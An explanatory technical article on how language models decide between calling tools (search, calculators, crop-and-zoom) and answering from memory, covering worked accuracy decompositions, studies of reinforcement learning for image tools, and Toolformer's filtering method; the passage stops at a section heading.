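# Learning when to call tools or search and when to answer from parametric memory

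## What does a model decide when it calls a tool?

In research on language models, tool use means letting a model send requests to outside programs while it writes an answer. These are usually search engines, calculators and code interpreters, which run short pieces of code. Such tools help because a model's knowledge stops where its training data stop, and models are often unreliable even at adding numbers, as *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) notes in its background discussion. Instead of searching, a model with a search engine can also answer from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For many questions, this is quicker, cheaper and just as accurate.

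Parametric memory is whatever a model can recall or compute from its weights alone ("parameter" is another word for a weight). Training adjusts the weights to give likely continuations of text high probabilities, so a model trained on thousands of sentences about Paris will complete "the capital of France is" correctly. Nobody can look up a fact by reading the weights, however. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) contrasts parametric memory with non-parametric memory, which is text that a system fetches from outside and places in the model's context. The context is all the text the model takes in before it writes the next word.

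### The mechanics of a call

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the context so far. A tool call is text that the model produces in just this way. Take a problem from Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*: multiply 4,834,314,033,913 by itself. The developer has already put a description of a calculator into the context, with its name and the input that it accepts. Then:

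1. The model writes a marker that opens a tool call, followed by the calculator's name and the expression to evaluate.
2. Generation pauses. A program outside the model reads the call and runs the calculation.
3. The program inserts the result, 23,370,592,178,488,182,514,091,569, into the context.
4. Generation resumes. The model now conditions on the result as it does on any other text, and it either writes an answer or opens another call.

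When a model calls a tool, it writes a structured request, and code outside the model carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes this arrangement as a contract. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange between application and model.

"Decide" therefore has a modest meaning here. A model decides to call when it writes the opening marker instead of something else. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, express this as a probability:

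P(call) = p(marker) / [p(marker) + p(best other token)]

If the model always writes its most probable token, it calls the tool exactly when P(call) exceeds one half. A model may first write out its reasoning about whether to search, but that reasoning affects the decision only by changing P(call).

Many systems never let the model decide whether to call a tool. In the main experiments of Mallen and colleagues, a retrieval program attached one Wikipedia paragraph to each of 14,000 questions, whether or not the model needed it. Many of the questions were about obscure people and places. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-3, the paragraph turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where it helped, but in only 14% of the cases where it did harm. GPT-3 is long out of date, and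 so are these percentages, but irrelevant text in the context can still lead a model away from an answer it would have given unaided.

Mallen and colleagues then tested a system that retrieved only when the Wikipedia page for the question's subject had few enough visits. For the larger models, this worked better than retrieving every time. The rule was still separate from the model. When the model itself chooses whether to call a tool, that decision is part of the text it generates, so training can change it.

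### Four choices inside one call

A model that uses tools decides whether to call one, which one to call, what to send it, and how to use the reply. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) built training data that separate these decisions. They split each question into steps and marked whether each step needed a tool. For each step that did, they added the tool (a code interpreter, a search engine or a question back to the user), its input, and its output, which later steps could use.

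Whether to call a tool is a question of *when*, while what to send and how to use the reply are questions of *how*. The choice of tool falls between the two, because a model that sends a history question to a calculator was arguably right to call a tool but wasted the call on the wrong one. Experiments can avoid this difficulty by offering one tool at a time, as Wu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues did.

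Developers tend to discuss when to use tools alongside how to use them. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, written for two of the company's 2025 reasoning models, credits training with better reasoning about "when and how to use tools". That may well be true, but a model can improve at either without the other. For example, Wu and colleagues gave a small Llama model from Meta a calculator and a set of word problems with deliberately large numbers. It called the calculator on 97% of them and got 2% right. When the experimenters let through only its earliest calls, enough to cover 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. Even on problems it could not solve alone, it often failed to use the calculator successfully, so calling more often would not have helped.

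### Need belongs to a question and a model together

A model needs a tool for a question if it cannot answer reliably without one. For very easy or very hard questions, this depends little on the model. Most current models can multiply 34 by 75 unaided, and few could square a thirteen-digit number in a single line. The same is true of factual questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, gives the capital of France as an example of a fact that never changes, and any usable model can supply it. Wu and colleagues, drawing on real chat logs, asked models what they knew about "CDA01", which search results identify as a part number for a current transformer, a component of electricity meters. Few models are likely to have that in memory.

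The interesting cases are in the middle, such as 867 × 671. Cheng and colleagues gave four small open models the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without a calculator. They counted a problem as needing the calculator if the model failed any of its ten attempts. By that standard, Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, needed a calculator for about 14% of the problems, and the smallest Llama needed one for about 52%. A person who labelled each problem as "needs a calculator" or "does not" would therefore have been wrong about at least one of those two models on more than a third of the problems.

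A model is more likely to need a search for an obscure fact than for a famous one, and researchers have revised their view of how much a larger model reduces that need. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. On their 4,000 least popular questions, models of very different sizes all scored between 15% and 19%. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes other work in which accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has never stored from facts that it has stored but fails to recall. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested. Many of their remaining errors were failures of recall, and letting the model reason at length before answering recovered some of those facts. The same model might therefore need a search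 when it must answer at once but not when it can reason first.

Need also depends on where a researcher draws the line, and studies draw it in different places:

- Cheng and colleagues demand ten correct answers out of ten.
- *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) makes the model answer without tools and counts the task as needing one if it fails.
- Wu and colleagues score the unaided answer and set a threshold. For open-ended descriptions, an answer passes if at least about nine-tenths of its claims are correct.

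A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting it right ten times in a row, so the strictest test, which requires all ten answers to be correct, will usually count that question as needing a tool. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts from five to fifteen, the average share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a calculator rose from 26% to 35%.

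The benefit of a call differs from the need for one. Benefit is the chance of a correct answer with the call minus the chance without it. Wu and colleagues point out that need limits benefit, because a model that already answers perfectly has nothing to gain from a call. A call can also make a good answer worse. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had described a subject well from memory, a compulsory search made its description less accurate 32% of the time. One such subject was "Sky Blue", which the model had correctly described as a colour. Benefit is also harder to predict than need because it depends on what the tool will return and how the model will use it.

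### The four cells

Crossing need with action gives four cells. The examples are for an imaginary small model.

| | The model calls | The model does not call |
|---|---|---|
| **It needed the tool** | Needed and called: it searches for "CDA01" | Needed and not called (underuse): it writes out a thirteen-digit square from memory |
| **It did not need the tool** | Not needed and called (overuse): it searches for the capital of France | Not needed and not called: it multiplies 34 by 75 directly |

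Qian and colleagues measure the rate of overuse as α × β, where α is the share of all questions that the model can answer correctly without tools, and β is the share of *those* on which it calls a tool anyway. A model that could answer 80% of questions alone, and calls a tool on half of those, has an overuse rate of 40%. Cheng and colleagues add overuse and underuse together and find that their four models make one of these two errors on between a quarter and a half of questions.

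The cells measure whether the model made the right decision, not whether its answer was correct. A model can search when it should and then misread the page, or skip a search it needed and guess correctly. Because accuracy alone mixes the decision with everything that follows it, any claim that training improved a model's decisions needs evidence from the cells or a similar measure.

### Three ways to train the decision

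In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model finished examples and adjust its weights to make each token in those examples more likely. Someone must therefore decide beforehand where the examples should call tools. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write most of their worked solutions, including a sentence at each step on why memory was enough or a tool was necessary. They then trained five models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on these solutions. One drawback is that all five learned from the same labels for when to use a tool, although a step that is too hard for the smallest model may be easy for the largest.

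Self-supervised training takes its signal from the text itself rather than from a teacher. In ordinary pre-training, the long first phase, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the text supplies the right answer at every position. Toolformer (Schick et al., 2023) is the best-known application of this idea to tools. It inserts trial calls into ordinary text, checks whether each result makes the following words easier for the model to predict, and keeps the calls that pass as training examples. Because the check uses the model's own predictions, the remaining calls reflect that model's gaps rather than a teacher's estimate of them.

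Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward does not itself use worked examples. The model makes several complete attempts at a question, called rollouts, including any tool calls. A checker gives each rollout 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In a common version, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If three of eight rollouts succeed, the average is 0.375, so each success has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure −0.375. Training then makes the model's tokens in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failures less likely. In this simple form, every token the model wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the outcome. This includes the marker that opened the call, the search query, and the reasoning after the results came back.

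Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each independent attempt at a question has a 10% chance of being correct, the model's pass@1 is 10% and its pass@32 is about 97%.

### A test case for elicitation

That gap between one attempt and many is central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or elicits existing ones, meaning that it makes the model use them reliably. When training raises a model's success rate from one in ten to nine in ten, either could explain the improvement. For most reasoning skills, it is hard to tell which does. For example, no marker in the text shows where a model begins to check its own work, and experimenters can't remove the checking without changing the rest of the reasoning.

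Tool calls are much easier to study. They are visible in the transcript, so anyone can count how often a model calls a tool and on which questions. Experimenters can remove the tool to measure the model's accuracy from memory, before and after training. They can also force the choice. Wu and colleagues ran every question with no tool, with a compulsory call, and with the model's own choice. Cheng and colleagues controlled the tokens directly, either forcing the marker that opens a call or blocking it. Commercial systems offer some of the same control. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists settings that leave the choice to the model, require it to use some tool, require a particular tool, or forbid all tools.

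In July 2026 Anthropic's interface rejected forced tool calls whenever the model was using extended reasoning, and it rejected them altogether for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. A forced call may also differ from one the model would have made on its own. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, if a model did not make a call when told to, their program made the call anyway and used the original question as the query, which is cruder than what the model might have written itself.

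## How can a gain in accuracy be divided between deciding and using?

Suppose training raises a model's accuracy with a search engine from 52% to 63%. The model may have become better at choosing when to search, at writing queries, or at answering from memory. Experimenters can partly separate these effects by running the same questions with and without the tool and doing some algebra on the results.

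### Three parts of a score

For a question x, let p0 be the model's chance of success if it makes no call and p1 its chance if it makes one. The benefit of a call is d = p1 − p0. If the model calls with probability c, its chance of getting the question right is

(1 − c) × p0 + c × p1 = p0 + c × d

Accuracy is the average of this over all questions. Writing E for an average,

accuracy = E[p0] + E[c × d]

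The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. That gives

accuracy = E[p0] + E[c] × E[d] + Cov(c, d)

E[p0] is tool-free accuracy, the model's accuracy if it never calls a tool. E[c] × E[d], the call rate times the average benefit of a call, is what the model would add to that accuracy by calling equally often on randomly chosen questions. Cov(c, d) is what it adds or loses through its choice of questions. This term is positive if the model tends to call on questions where calling helps more, and zero if it calls on every question or none.

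Only the covariance strictly measures decision quality, because only it depends on which questions get a call. Statisticians make the same comparison for treatment rules. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) compares a rule that decides which cases to treat with one that treats the same proportion of cases at random.

The strict sense is also narrow. Suppose a model calls the tool on a random half of its questions and then learns to call it on all of them. If calls usually help, the model now decides better, but its covariance stays at zero. The improvement appears in the middle term, which mixes the two skills because the call rate is a decision, while the average benefit depends largely on how well the model uses the tool.

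### A hundred questions

A hypothetical model has a search engine and 100 questions to answer. On 40 of them, it has a 0.9 chance of being right from memory and a 0.8 chance with a search, because a page sometimes misleads it. On the other 60, it has a 0.1 chance from memory and a 0.5 chance with a search. The average benefit of a call is therefore 0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.20, or 20 points. The table splits the expected score under several policies for when to search.

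| How the model calls | Call rate | Tool-free accuracy | Call rate × average benefit | Placement (covariance) | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 42 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| At random, half the time | 50% | 42 | 10 | 0 | 52 |
| On 10% of known and 90% of unknown questions | 58% | 42 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 63.2 |
| At random, half the time, with better use (p1 = 0.9 and 0.7) | 50% | 42 | 18 | 0 | 60 |
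| Always | 100% | 42 | 20 | 0 | 62 |
| Only on unknown questions (perfect choice) | 60% | 42 | 12 | 12 | 66 |

The model in the third row predicts well whether it can answer without searching. Its decisions gain 11.2 points over searching at random half the time, but only 1.2 points over searching every time. Both comparisons are correct, so a paper can make decision training look important or trivial by choosing which one to report.

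The reason lies in the ceiling. With its present ability and its present use of the tool, the model can do no better than E[max(p0, p1)], which means taking the better option on every question. That ceiling exceeds the score of always calling by exactly the harm that needless calls would have done:

E[max(p0, p1)] − E[p1] = E[max(0, −d)]

In the example this is 40 questions times 0.1, or 4 points. If the model used the tool as well as it does in the fourth row, a call would never lower its chance of answering correctly. Always calling would then score 78, which no policy could beat, and good decisions about when to call would save only time and money.

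Real models show the same pattern. In the three-way comparison by Wu and colleagues, seven models described subjects from chat logs. The descriptions were scored from 0 to 1 rather than marked right or wrong, but the identity holds for any score. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.61 without search and 0.76 with compulsory search. When it could choose, it searched on 30% of the subjects and scored 0.72. Random searching at that rate would have given 0.61 + 0.30 × 0.15, or about 0.655, so placement accounts for about 6 or 7 of the 11 points it gained. Although it chose well, it still scored 4 points lower than with compulsory search, which requires no judgement. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, placement added about 4 points, and the model again scored slightly lower when it chose than when it had to search. For the other five models, placement added 2 points or less. It could not make a difference for two of them,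 because Llama searched every time and Mistral never did.

Wu and colleagues also report an "optimal" score, 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B, by keeping whichever of the two recorded answers scored higher. They rightly describe this as an upper bound in hindsight. It can exceed the average score from perfect decisions about when to search, because picking the better answer afterward also takes advantage of chance differences between the two attempts. In the worked example, suppose an experimenter runs each question once without a search and once with one. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.98 on a known question and 0.55 on an unknown one. The hindsight score would be 72.2, though no way of deciding could average more than 66. Such luck may explain part of GPT-5.5's hindsight score of 0.94, compared with 0.85 without search and 0.86 with it, because Wu and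 colleagues had to sample its answers with some randomness. They ran the open models without sampling randomness, so luck probably inflates those models' hindsight scores less.

### Crop-and-zoom: the same model with and without its tool

The identity describes a model at one point in training. To find out what training changes, experimenters need to repeat the paired test at many points. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, did this with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text.

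Ma and colleagues trained two small models from Alibaba with a crop-and-zoom tool. The model gives the corners of a rectangle, and a program adds an enlarged view of that part of the image to the context. The older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had no specific training with this tool, whereas the developers of Qwen3-VL-8B had already trained it to crop and zoom. Both then went through reinforcement learning on about 15,000 questions, roughly four-fifths of which were about high-resolution images. Each model made eight rollouts per question and received an outcome reward, with no bonus for using the tool.

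Ma and colleagues tested 21 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of each model, one from before training and one from after every 80 updates, up to 1,600. They ran each checkpoint twice on six benchmarks of fine visual detail. In the tool-free test, the model received only the image and the question. In the tool-available test, its context also included the tool's description, or schema, and the model could choose whether to call the tool.

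They call the method MED, for Measure, Explain, Diagnose. The measuring step needs only a subtraction. Let G be accuracy with the tool available minus tool-free accuracy, at the same checkpoint. Then, from the start of training to any later point,

change in accuracy with the tool = change in tool-free accuracy + change in G

The next table gives the two ends of training, averaged over the six benchmarks (differences are taken before rounding).

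| | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool available | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| G, in points | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.2 | +4.9 |
| Calls that rescued a question the model failed alone | 10% | 13% | 41% | 37% |
| Calls that spoiled a question the model got right alone | 40% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

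Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 23.4 points with the tool available and by 15.0 points without it. The 8.4-point difference is the change in G, which is accuracy with the tool available minus accuracy without it. G was negative before training, and about three-quarters of the change only brought it up to zero.

During training, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose faster without the zoom tool than with it, and the tool's advantage shrank by about 3 points. The tool had fewer failures to correct, because the model alone failed on 47% of questions before training and 31% after. Per hundred such failures, the tool's net advantage went from about 18 questions to 16, so the smaller overall advantage doesn't mean the model lost its ability to zoom.

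Ma and colleagues summarise the split as a single share. They plot the changes in tool-free accuracy and in G over the whole of training, take the absolute area under each curve, and divide the area for G by the sum of the two. The share is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, with fairly wide 95% intervals (0.20 to 0.41, and 0.10 to 0.31). Because the areas ignore sign, these are shares of total movement rather than of the gain, and for Qwen3-VL the 0.22 reflects a tool advantage that was shrinking.

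### Gains, harms and their factors

A small G can hide large gains and losses that offset each other, so the explaining step splits G into its components. Ma and colleagues sort questions by whether the model answers them correctly without the tool, then examine how the results change when the tool is available.

| | The model called | The model did not call |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the tool, right with it available | Call gain | Schema gain |
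| Right without the tool, wrong with it available | Call harm | Schema harm |

Counting each cell as a share of all questions,

G = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

The schema terms cover questions where the model's answer changed even though it never used the tool. A tool's description can distract a model, but Ma and colleagues warn against attributing these terms entirely to the description. If the model answers a question inconsistently, any change to the prompt may change its answer.

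In the diagnosing step, each term becomes a product of what they call mass, policy and quality. For call gain,

call gain = share of questions failed alone × share of those on which the model calls × share of those calls that end in a correct answer

Call gain is the product of three factors called mass, policy and quality. Mass is the share of questions the model fails without tools. Policy covers when the model uses tools, measured as the share of those failed questions on which it makes a call. Quality covers how it uses them, measured as the share of the called questions it then gets right. If a model fails 40% of questions alone, calls on half of those and gets 30% of the called ones right, its call gain is 6 points. Because mass falls as the model improves, call gain can shrink even when policy and quality stay the same.

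Over training, Qwen2.5-VL's call gain rose early, levelled off and then fell slightly, while Qwen3-VL's declined throughout. The harms fell in both models. In Qwen2.5-VL, this was mostly because the presence of the tool schema caused fewer errors on questions it answered without calling, whereas in Qwen3-VL it was mostly because the model's own calls caused fewer errors.

The factor that changed most was quality on questions the models could already answer. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on such a question, it ended with a wrong answer 40% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Quality hardly changed on questions the models could not answer on their own. Qwen2.5-VL's rescue rate went from 10% to 13%, well within the uncertainty (the interval before training runs from 3% to 17%), and Qwen3-VL's went from 41% to 37%, also within the uncertainty. Ma and colleagues conclude that the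 models learned to keep the tool from causing errors but did not master it.

The flat rescue rate might hide real progress, because the easier failures drop out as the model improves and the hard ones remain. Ma and colleagues therefore followed the questions that each model had failed at the start. The rescue rate on that fixed set rose substantially. But this set can overstate progress, because it includes questions that the model had since learned to answer without a tool, where a call had nothing left to rescue. The fairest comparison uses only questions that the model failed without a tool both at the start and later. On those, the rescue rate again improved little, which supports their conclusion.

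On three of the benchmarks, the trained Qwen2.5-VL failed 370 questions both with and without the tool, as it had before training. It made no call on 271 of them. Two of the researchers examined 100 of these 271 and judged that it should have called on 82. On the other 99 of the 370, it called and still failed: it cropped the wrong region 52 times, cropped the right region but misanswered 37 times, and in 10 cases the detail remained too small or unclear even when enlarged. Many of the remaining errors are therefore errors in deciding when to call, but correcting them might not raise accuracy much. At a rescue rate of 13%, a Qwen2.5-VL that called on every question it failed alone would recover only about 5 questions in every 100, if the uncalled questions resembled the called ones.

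When a call rescued a question, the crop was usually the reason. Human reviewers and a Gemini model both judged the crop helpful in 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 rescues and 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82.

### Is tool-free accuracy a fair measure of ability?

The division depends on using tool-free accuracy as a proxy for what a model can do by itself. If practice with the tool improved the model's visual perception, gains that appear without the tool would still be due to it. Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool. The resulting models reached tool-free accuracies of 64.4% and 67.8%, against 63.6% and 68.1% for the models trained with the tool, so practice with the tool made almost no difference to what the models could do without it.

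They also tried rewarding tool use by adding 0.1 to the reward when a rollout both called the tool and got the answer right. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often, both on questions it failed alone and on those it could already answer. Call gain and call harm both rose, and its rescue rate improved only modestly. The bonus raised Qwen2.5-VL's call rate but did little to improve its choice of questions, while Qwen3-VL hardly changed.

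The study covers one tool and two models of similar size from one developer, and it measures accuracy without counting the cost of calls. Crop-and-zoom is also unusual because it returns an enlarged piece of an image the model already has, whereas a search engine can return a fact the model has never seen. Tool-free gains therefore probably matter more with crop-and-zoom than with search.

Two later studies of image agents reach compatible results using other methods. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, tested DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two open agents that write code to manipulate images or do calculations. Of the problems that each agent solved with tools, 93.2% (DeepEyesV2) and 96.0% (Thyme) were also solved by at least one of two tool-free alternatives. One was the same agent told not to write code, and the other was a separate model that Guo and colleagues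 trained only on text reasoning. Counting a success by either alternative inflates the overlap, so comparing each agent with and without tools is cleaner. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, having tools changed 9.3% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.4% from right to wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. In one case, an agent asked about the material of a glove wrote code that only reloaded the original photograph.

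The other study shows how misleading the tool's share of a gain can be. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples that used zooming and Python code, then gave each copy the same reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. One copy, fine-tuned on examples with four or more calls each, scored 43.5% with tools and 63.5% without them before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it scored 66.2% with tools and 68.9% without.

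Accuracy with tools thus rose by about 23 points, of which only 5 appeared in the tool-free test. By Ma and colleagues' subtraction, three-quarters of the gain came from the tool side. But the model's call rate also fell, from 51% of questions to 5%. If tools lowered accuracy only on the questions where the model called them, they lowered it there by about 40 points before reinforcement learning and nearly 50 after. On this rough estimate, the model got no better at using tools, and nearly all of the tool-side gain came from calling them less often.

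A second copy, which had learned from examples with a single tool call, called tools more often after reinforcement learning (on 75% of questions, up from 68%). Both before and after, its accuracy with tools was within a third of a percentage point of its accuracy without them. The two copies finished with similar accuracy (66.2% and 67.7%), although the first had almost stopped using tools and the second used them on most questions with no net effect on accuracy.

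Hu and colleagues offer a piece of theory for these movements. In an idealised model of outcome-only training on a single question, the chance of calling changes at a rate of

c × (1 − c) × (p1 − p0)

Calling becomes more likely on questions where it helps and less likely where it hurts, which improves the placement of calls. The factor c × (1 − c), where c is the probability of calling, is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never calls, so its behaviour changes slowly in those cases even if it is wrong. Real training, however, updates one set of weights for all questions, so a push towards calling on some questions can also make calls more likely on others where they are useless.

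### What blurs the line between when and how

Researchers usually measure how well a model uses a tool on the questions where it chose to call the tool, so changing when it calls alters the measure even if it uses the tool exactly as before. In the hundred-question example, 62% of searches end in a correct answer when the model searches at random. When it searches on 10% of the known questions and 90% of the unknown ones, only 52% do, because it now rarely searches on questions it would have got right anyway. Its apparent skill at searching drops by 10 points even though its overall score rises by 11.

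Comparing called with uncalled questions is even worse. The same well-judging model gets 79% right where it does not search and 52% right where it does. A reader could easily conclude that searching hurts, although the average benefit of a search is 20 points. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples with more reasoning before each call raised success among self-chosen calls on several benchmarks. Better tool use could explain that gain, but so could a shift towards calling on easier questions. Accuracy over all questions also rose, which is firmer evidence of improvement.

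MED reduces the problem by treating failures and successes separately, but the questions within each group still differ. For example, a model might answer 40 questions correctly without a tool, and a crop might always mislead it on 10 of them and never on the other 30. If the model calls the tool on all 40, its calls spoil a quarter of the answers. If it learns not to call on those 10, the spoilage rate falls to zero, and MED counts this as an improvement in quality, although the model changed only *when* it calls. Some of Qwen2.5-VL's fall from 40% to 4% could have come about this way, but Ma and colleagues' measurements cannot separate this effect from better use of the crops.

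Even when p0, p1 and c are known for every question, the division depends on which change is counted first. A model might improve from random calling with the old use (52 correct) to well-placed calling with the better use (74.4 correct). If the decisions change first, they add 11.2 points, which is half of the gain, and better use adds the other 11.2. If use changes first, it adds 8 points and the decisions add 14.4, which is nearly two-thirds of the gain.

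The two skills multiply each other, which is why no order is the right one. With two kinds of question, the covariance is

share known × share unknown × difference in call rates × difference in benefit

In the example, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.096. Better use widens the difference in benefit from 0.5 to 0.6, which raises the covariance to 0.115 without changing when the model calls. Averaging over both orders is a reasonable convention that attributes 12.8 points to decisions and 9.6 to use, but the split depends on that choice.

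Measuring p1 on every question also requires forced calls, which can be unnatural. Tool-free tests can be unnatural too, though less so. Guo and colleagues describe theirs as out of distribution because their agents had learned to work with code and were then instructed not to use it. Ma and colleagues left the schema out of their tool-free test for a similar reason. When they showed the untrained models the schema and then blocked every call, accuracy fell below the tool-free level by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL. A study that used this blocked condition as its baseline would overstate the tool's benefit, because the measured gain would include recovery from the drop that the test caused.

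Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Are Tools All We Need?* They introduced tool use in stages on grade-school arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant text. Qwen3-4B scored 85.4% when it reasoned freely with no tool, and 84.8% when the prompt imposed the format of tool calls but offered no tool. It scored 30.6% with a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful, and 52.1% with a working one. Zhang and colleagues attribute a loss of 54 points to the calling procedure and a gain of 21 points to real calculation.

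The total loss of 33 points is reliable, and striking for a model with a working calculator. The split is much less reliable, because a model that relies on a calculator and gets nothing back is worse off than one that never had a calculator. The dummy calculator may therefore account for part of the 54-point loss and part of the 21-point gain that follows.

Ma and colleagues avoided such artefacts by never forcing a call. As a result, they have no p1 for the questions on which the model chose not to zoom, so nobody can compute the covariance for their models.

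## What did Toolformer learn from its own predictions?

Ma and colleagues could not say what a crop would have done on the questions where their models chose not to zoom. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) bases its training method on the comparison they lacked. For every trial call, it measured how well a model predicted a piece of text with and without the call's result, then trained the model on the calls that had helped. Nobody told the model where the calls should go. This paper is more or less the start of learned calling, in which a model is trained to decide for itself when to call a tool.

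### Two half-solutions from 2022

In *TALM*, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) taught small T5 models to use a search tool and a program that evaluates formulas. They fine-tuned each model on a few demonstrations (150 for search), then had it attempt a large set of questions with known answers, up to 600 times each. They added the attempts that ended in the right answer to the training set for the next round. They point out that this loop is a special case of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, which makes it a precursor to later search agents.

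After two rounds of self-play, a model with 220 million parameters and a search tool beat a 3-billion-parameter model without one on Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google. The search index contained only passages that answered some question in the dataset, so searching was easier than on the open web. When Parisi and colleagues swapped in a public search engine, the model could describe Wordle, which the version without tools called "a word generator". But every training example contained a tool call, so the model learned from correct answers what to send the tool and how to interpret the result, but never had to decide whether to use it. *Tool-R0* (2026) takes self-play further by having one agent write the tasks and another solve them, without any demonstrations.

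*When Not to Trust Language Models* describes a rule that retrieves only when a subject's Wikipedia page has few enough visits. Popularity measured this way correlated with answering correctly from memory at roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for the smallest model. Retrieval helped most on rare subjects, where a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a retriever beat GPT-3 without one. On popular subjects it added little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

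Mallen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of question (who directed a film, where a person was born) by picking the value that gave the best accuracy on a development set. With one retriever, GPT-3 looked things up on only 40% of questions under this rule. Small models looked things up almost every time because they answered few questions better alone. The best combination scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best fixed policy. In that combination, GPT-3 wrote itself a background paragraph from memory before answering the popular questions.

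Page views are a clever stand-in for what a model knows, but they exist only for questions about a single subject with a Wikipedia page, so they can't be used to decide when a model should call a calculator. Toolformer instead uses how well the model predicts the words that come next, which can be measured at every point in any text.

### How the filter works

Schick and colleagues used GPT-J, an open 6.7-billion-parameter model, and ordinary web pages. They gave the model five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator, and a separate question-answering system. For each tool, they wrote a prompt with a few examples of text containing calls to it.

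1. GPT-J reads a document under that prompt. At each position i it gives some probability to opening a call, and the program keeps up to five positions where this probability exceeds 5%.
2. At each of those positions GPT-J writes up to five different calls.
3. The program executes them all.
4. A filter discards the calls whose results did not help GPT-J predict the text that follows.
5. The program inserts the surviving calls and their results into the documents, and GPT-J trains on the result by ordinary next-token prediction.

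The filter depends on a weighted loss. Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens of the document and let z be whatever the program places in front of it. Then

L_i(z) = −Σ_{j ≥ i} w_{j−i} × log p(x_j | z, x₁ … x_{j−1})

A high loss means that the model gave the actual words low probability. The weights w fall in a straight line, from 1/3 for the first token after the position to 1/15 for the fifth, and are zero after that. A result therefore has to be useful almost immediately. The filter compares two losses:

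L⁺ = L_i(the call with its result)

L⁻ = min[ L_i(nothing), L_i(the call without its result) ]

and keeps the call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

The threshold τ was 1 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, for which useful calls were scarce.

L⁻ is the lower of two baseline losses because the words of a call could reduce the loss even without a reply. For example, the prompt includes an example call with the question of who manufactures Coca-Cola, which hints that a manufacturer's name comes next. With the lower baseline, the filter counts only the improvement that comes from the tool's reply.

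This label captures *when* to call a tool because a loss can't fall below zero. L⁻ − L⁺ therefore can't exceed L⁻, so with τ = 1 a call can survive only where L⁻ is at least 1. With natural logarithms, that means GPT-J gave the next five tokens a weighted geometric mean probability of at most about 37%. Where GPT-J already predicted those tokens well, even a perfect tool result can't produce a training example. A call is also discarded if GPT-J predicted them poorly but the result was useless, because L⁺ stays high. The filter therefore keeps a call only where GPT-J, the model that will be trained on the examples, predicted poorly without the result and better with it.

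Examples from the paper show how the filter works. A call to the question-answering system, placed just before the length of the Nile, returned "6,853 km" and lowered the loss by 2.08. In a medical text that read "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J made a meaningless calculation, dividing 85 by 23, and the loss rose very slightly. On a page with the phrase "catch this fast train to success", a Wikipedia search returned a Canadian hit single from 1971. The song was irrelevant, but the result still lowered the loss by 0.92, just under the usual threshold.

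The label is also imperfect because a call that helps predict a web page may not help answer a question. Schick and colleagues dropped every document in which no call survived filtering, so GPT-J was trained on many places where a call was not worth making but never on a whole document without one. The method was also inefficient, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

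### Results with the tool switched off

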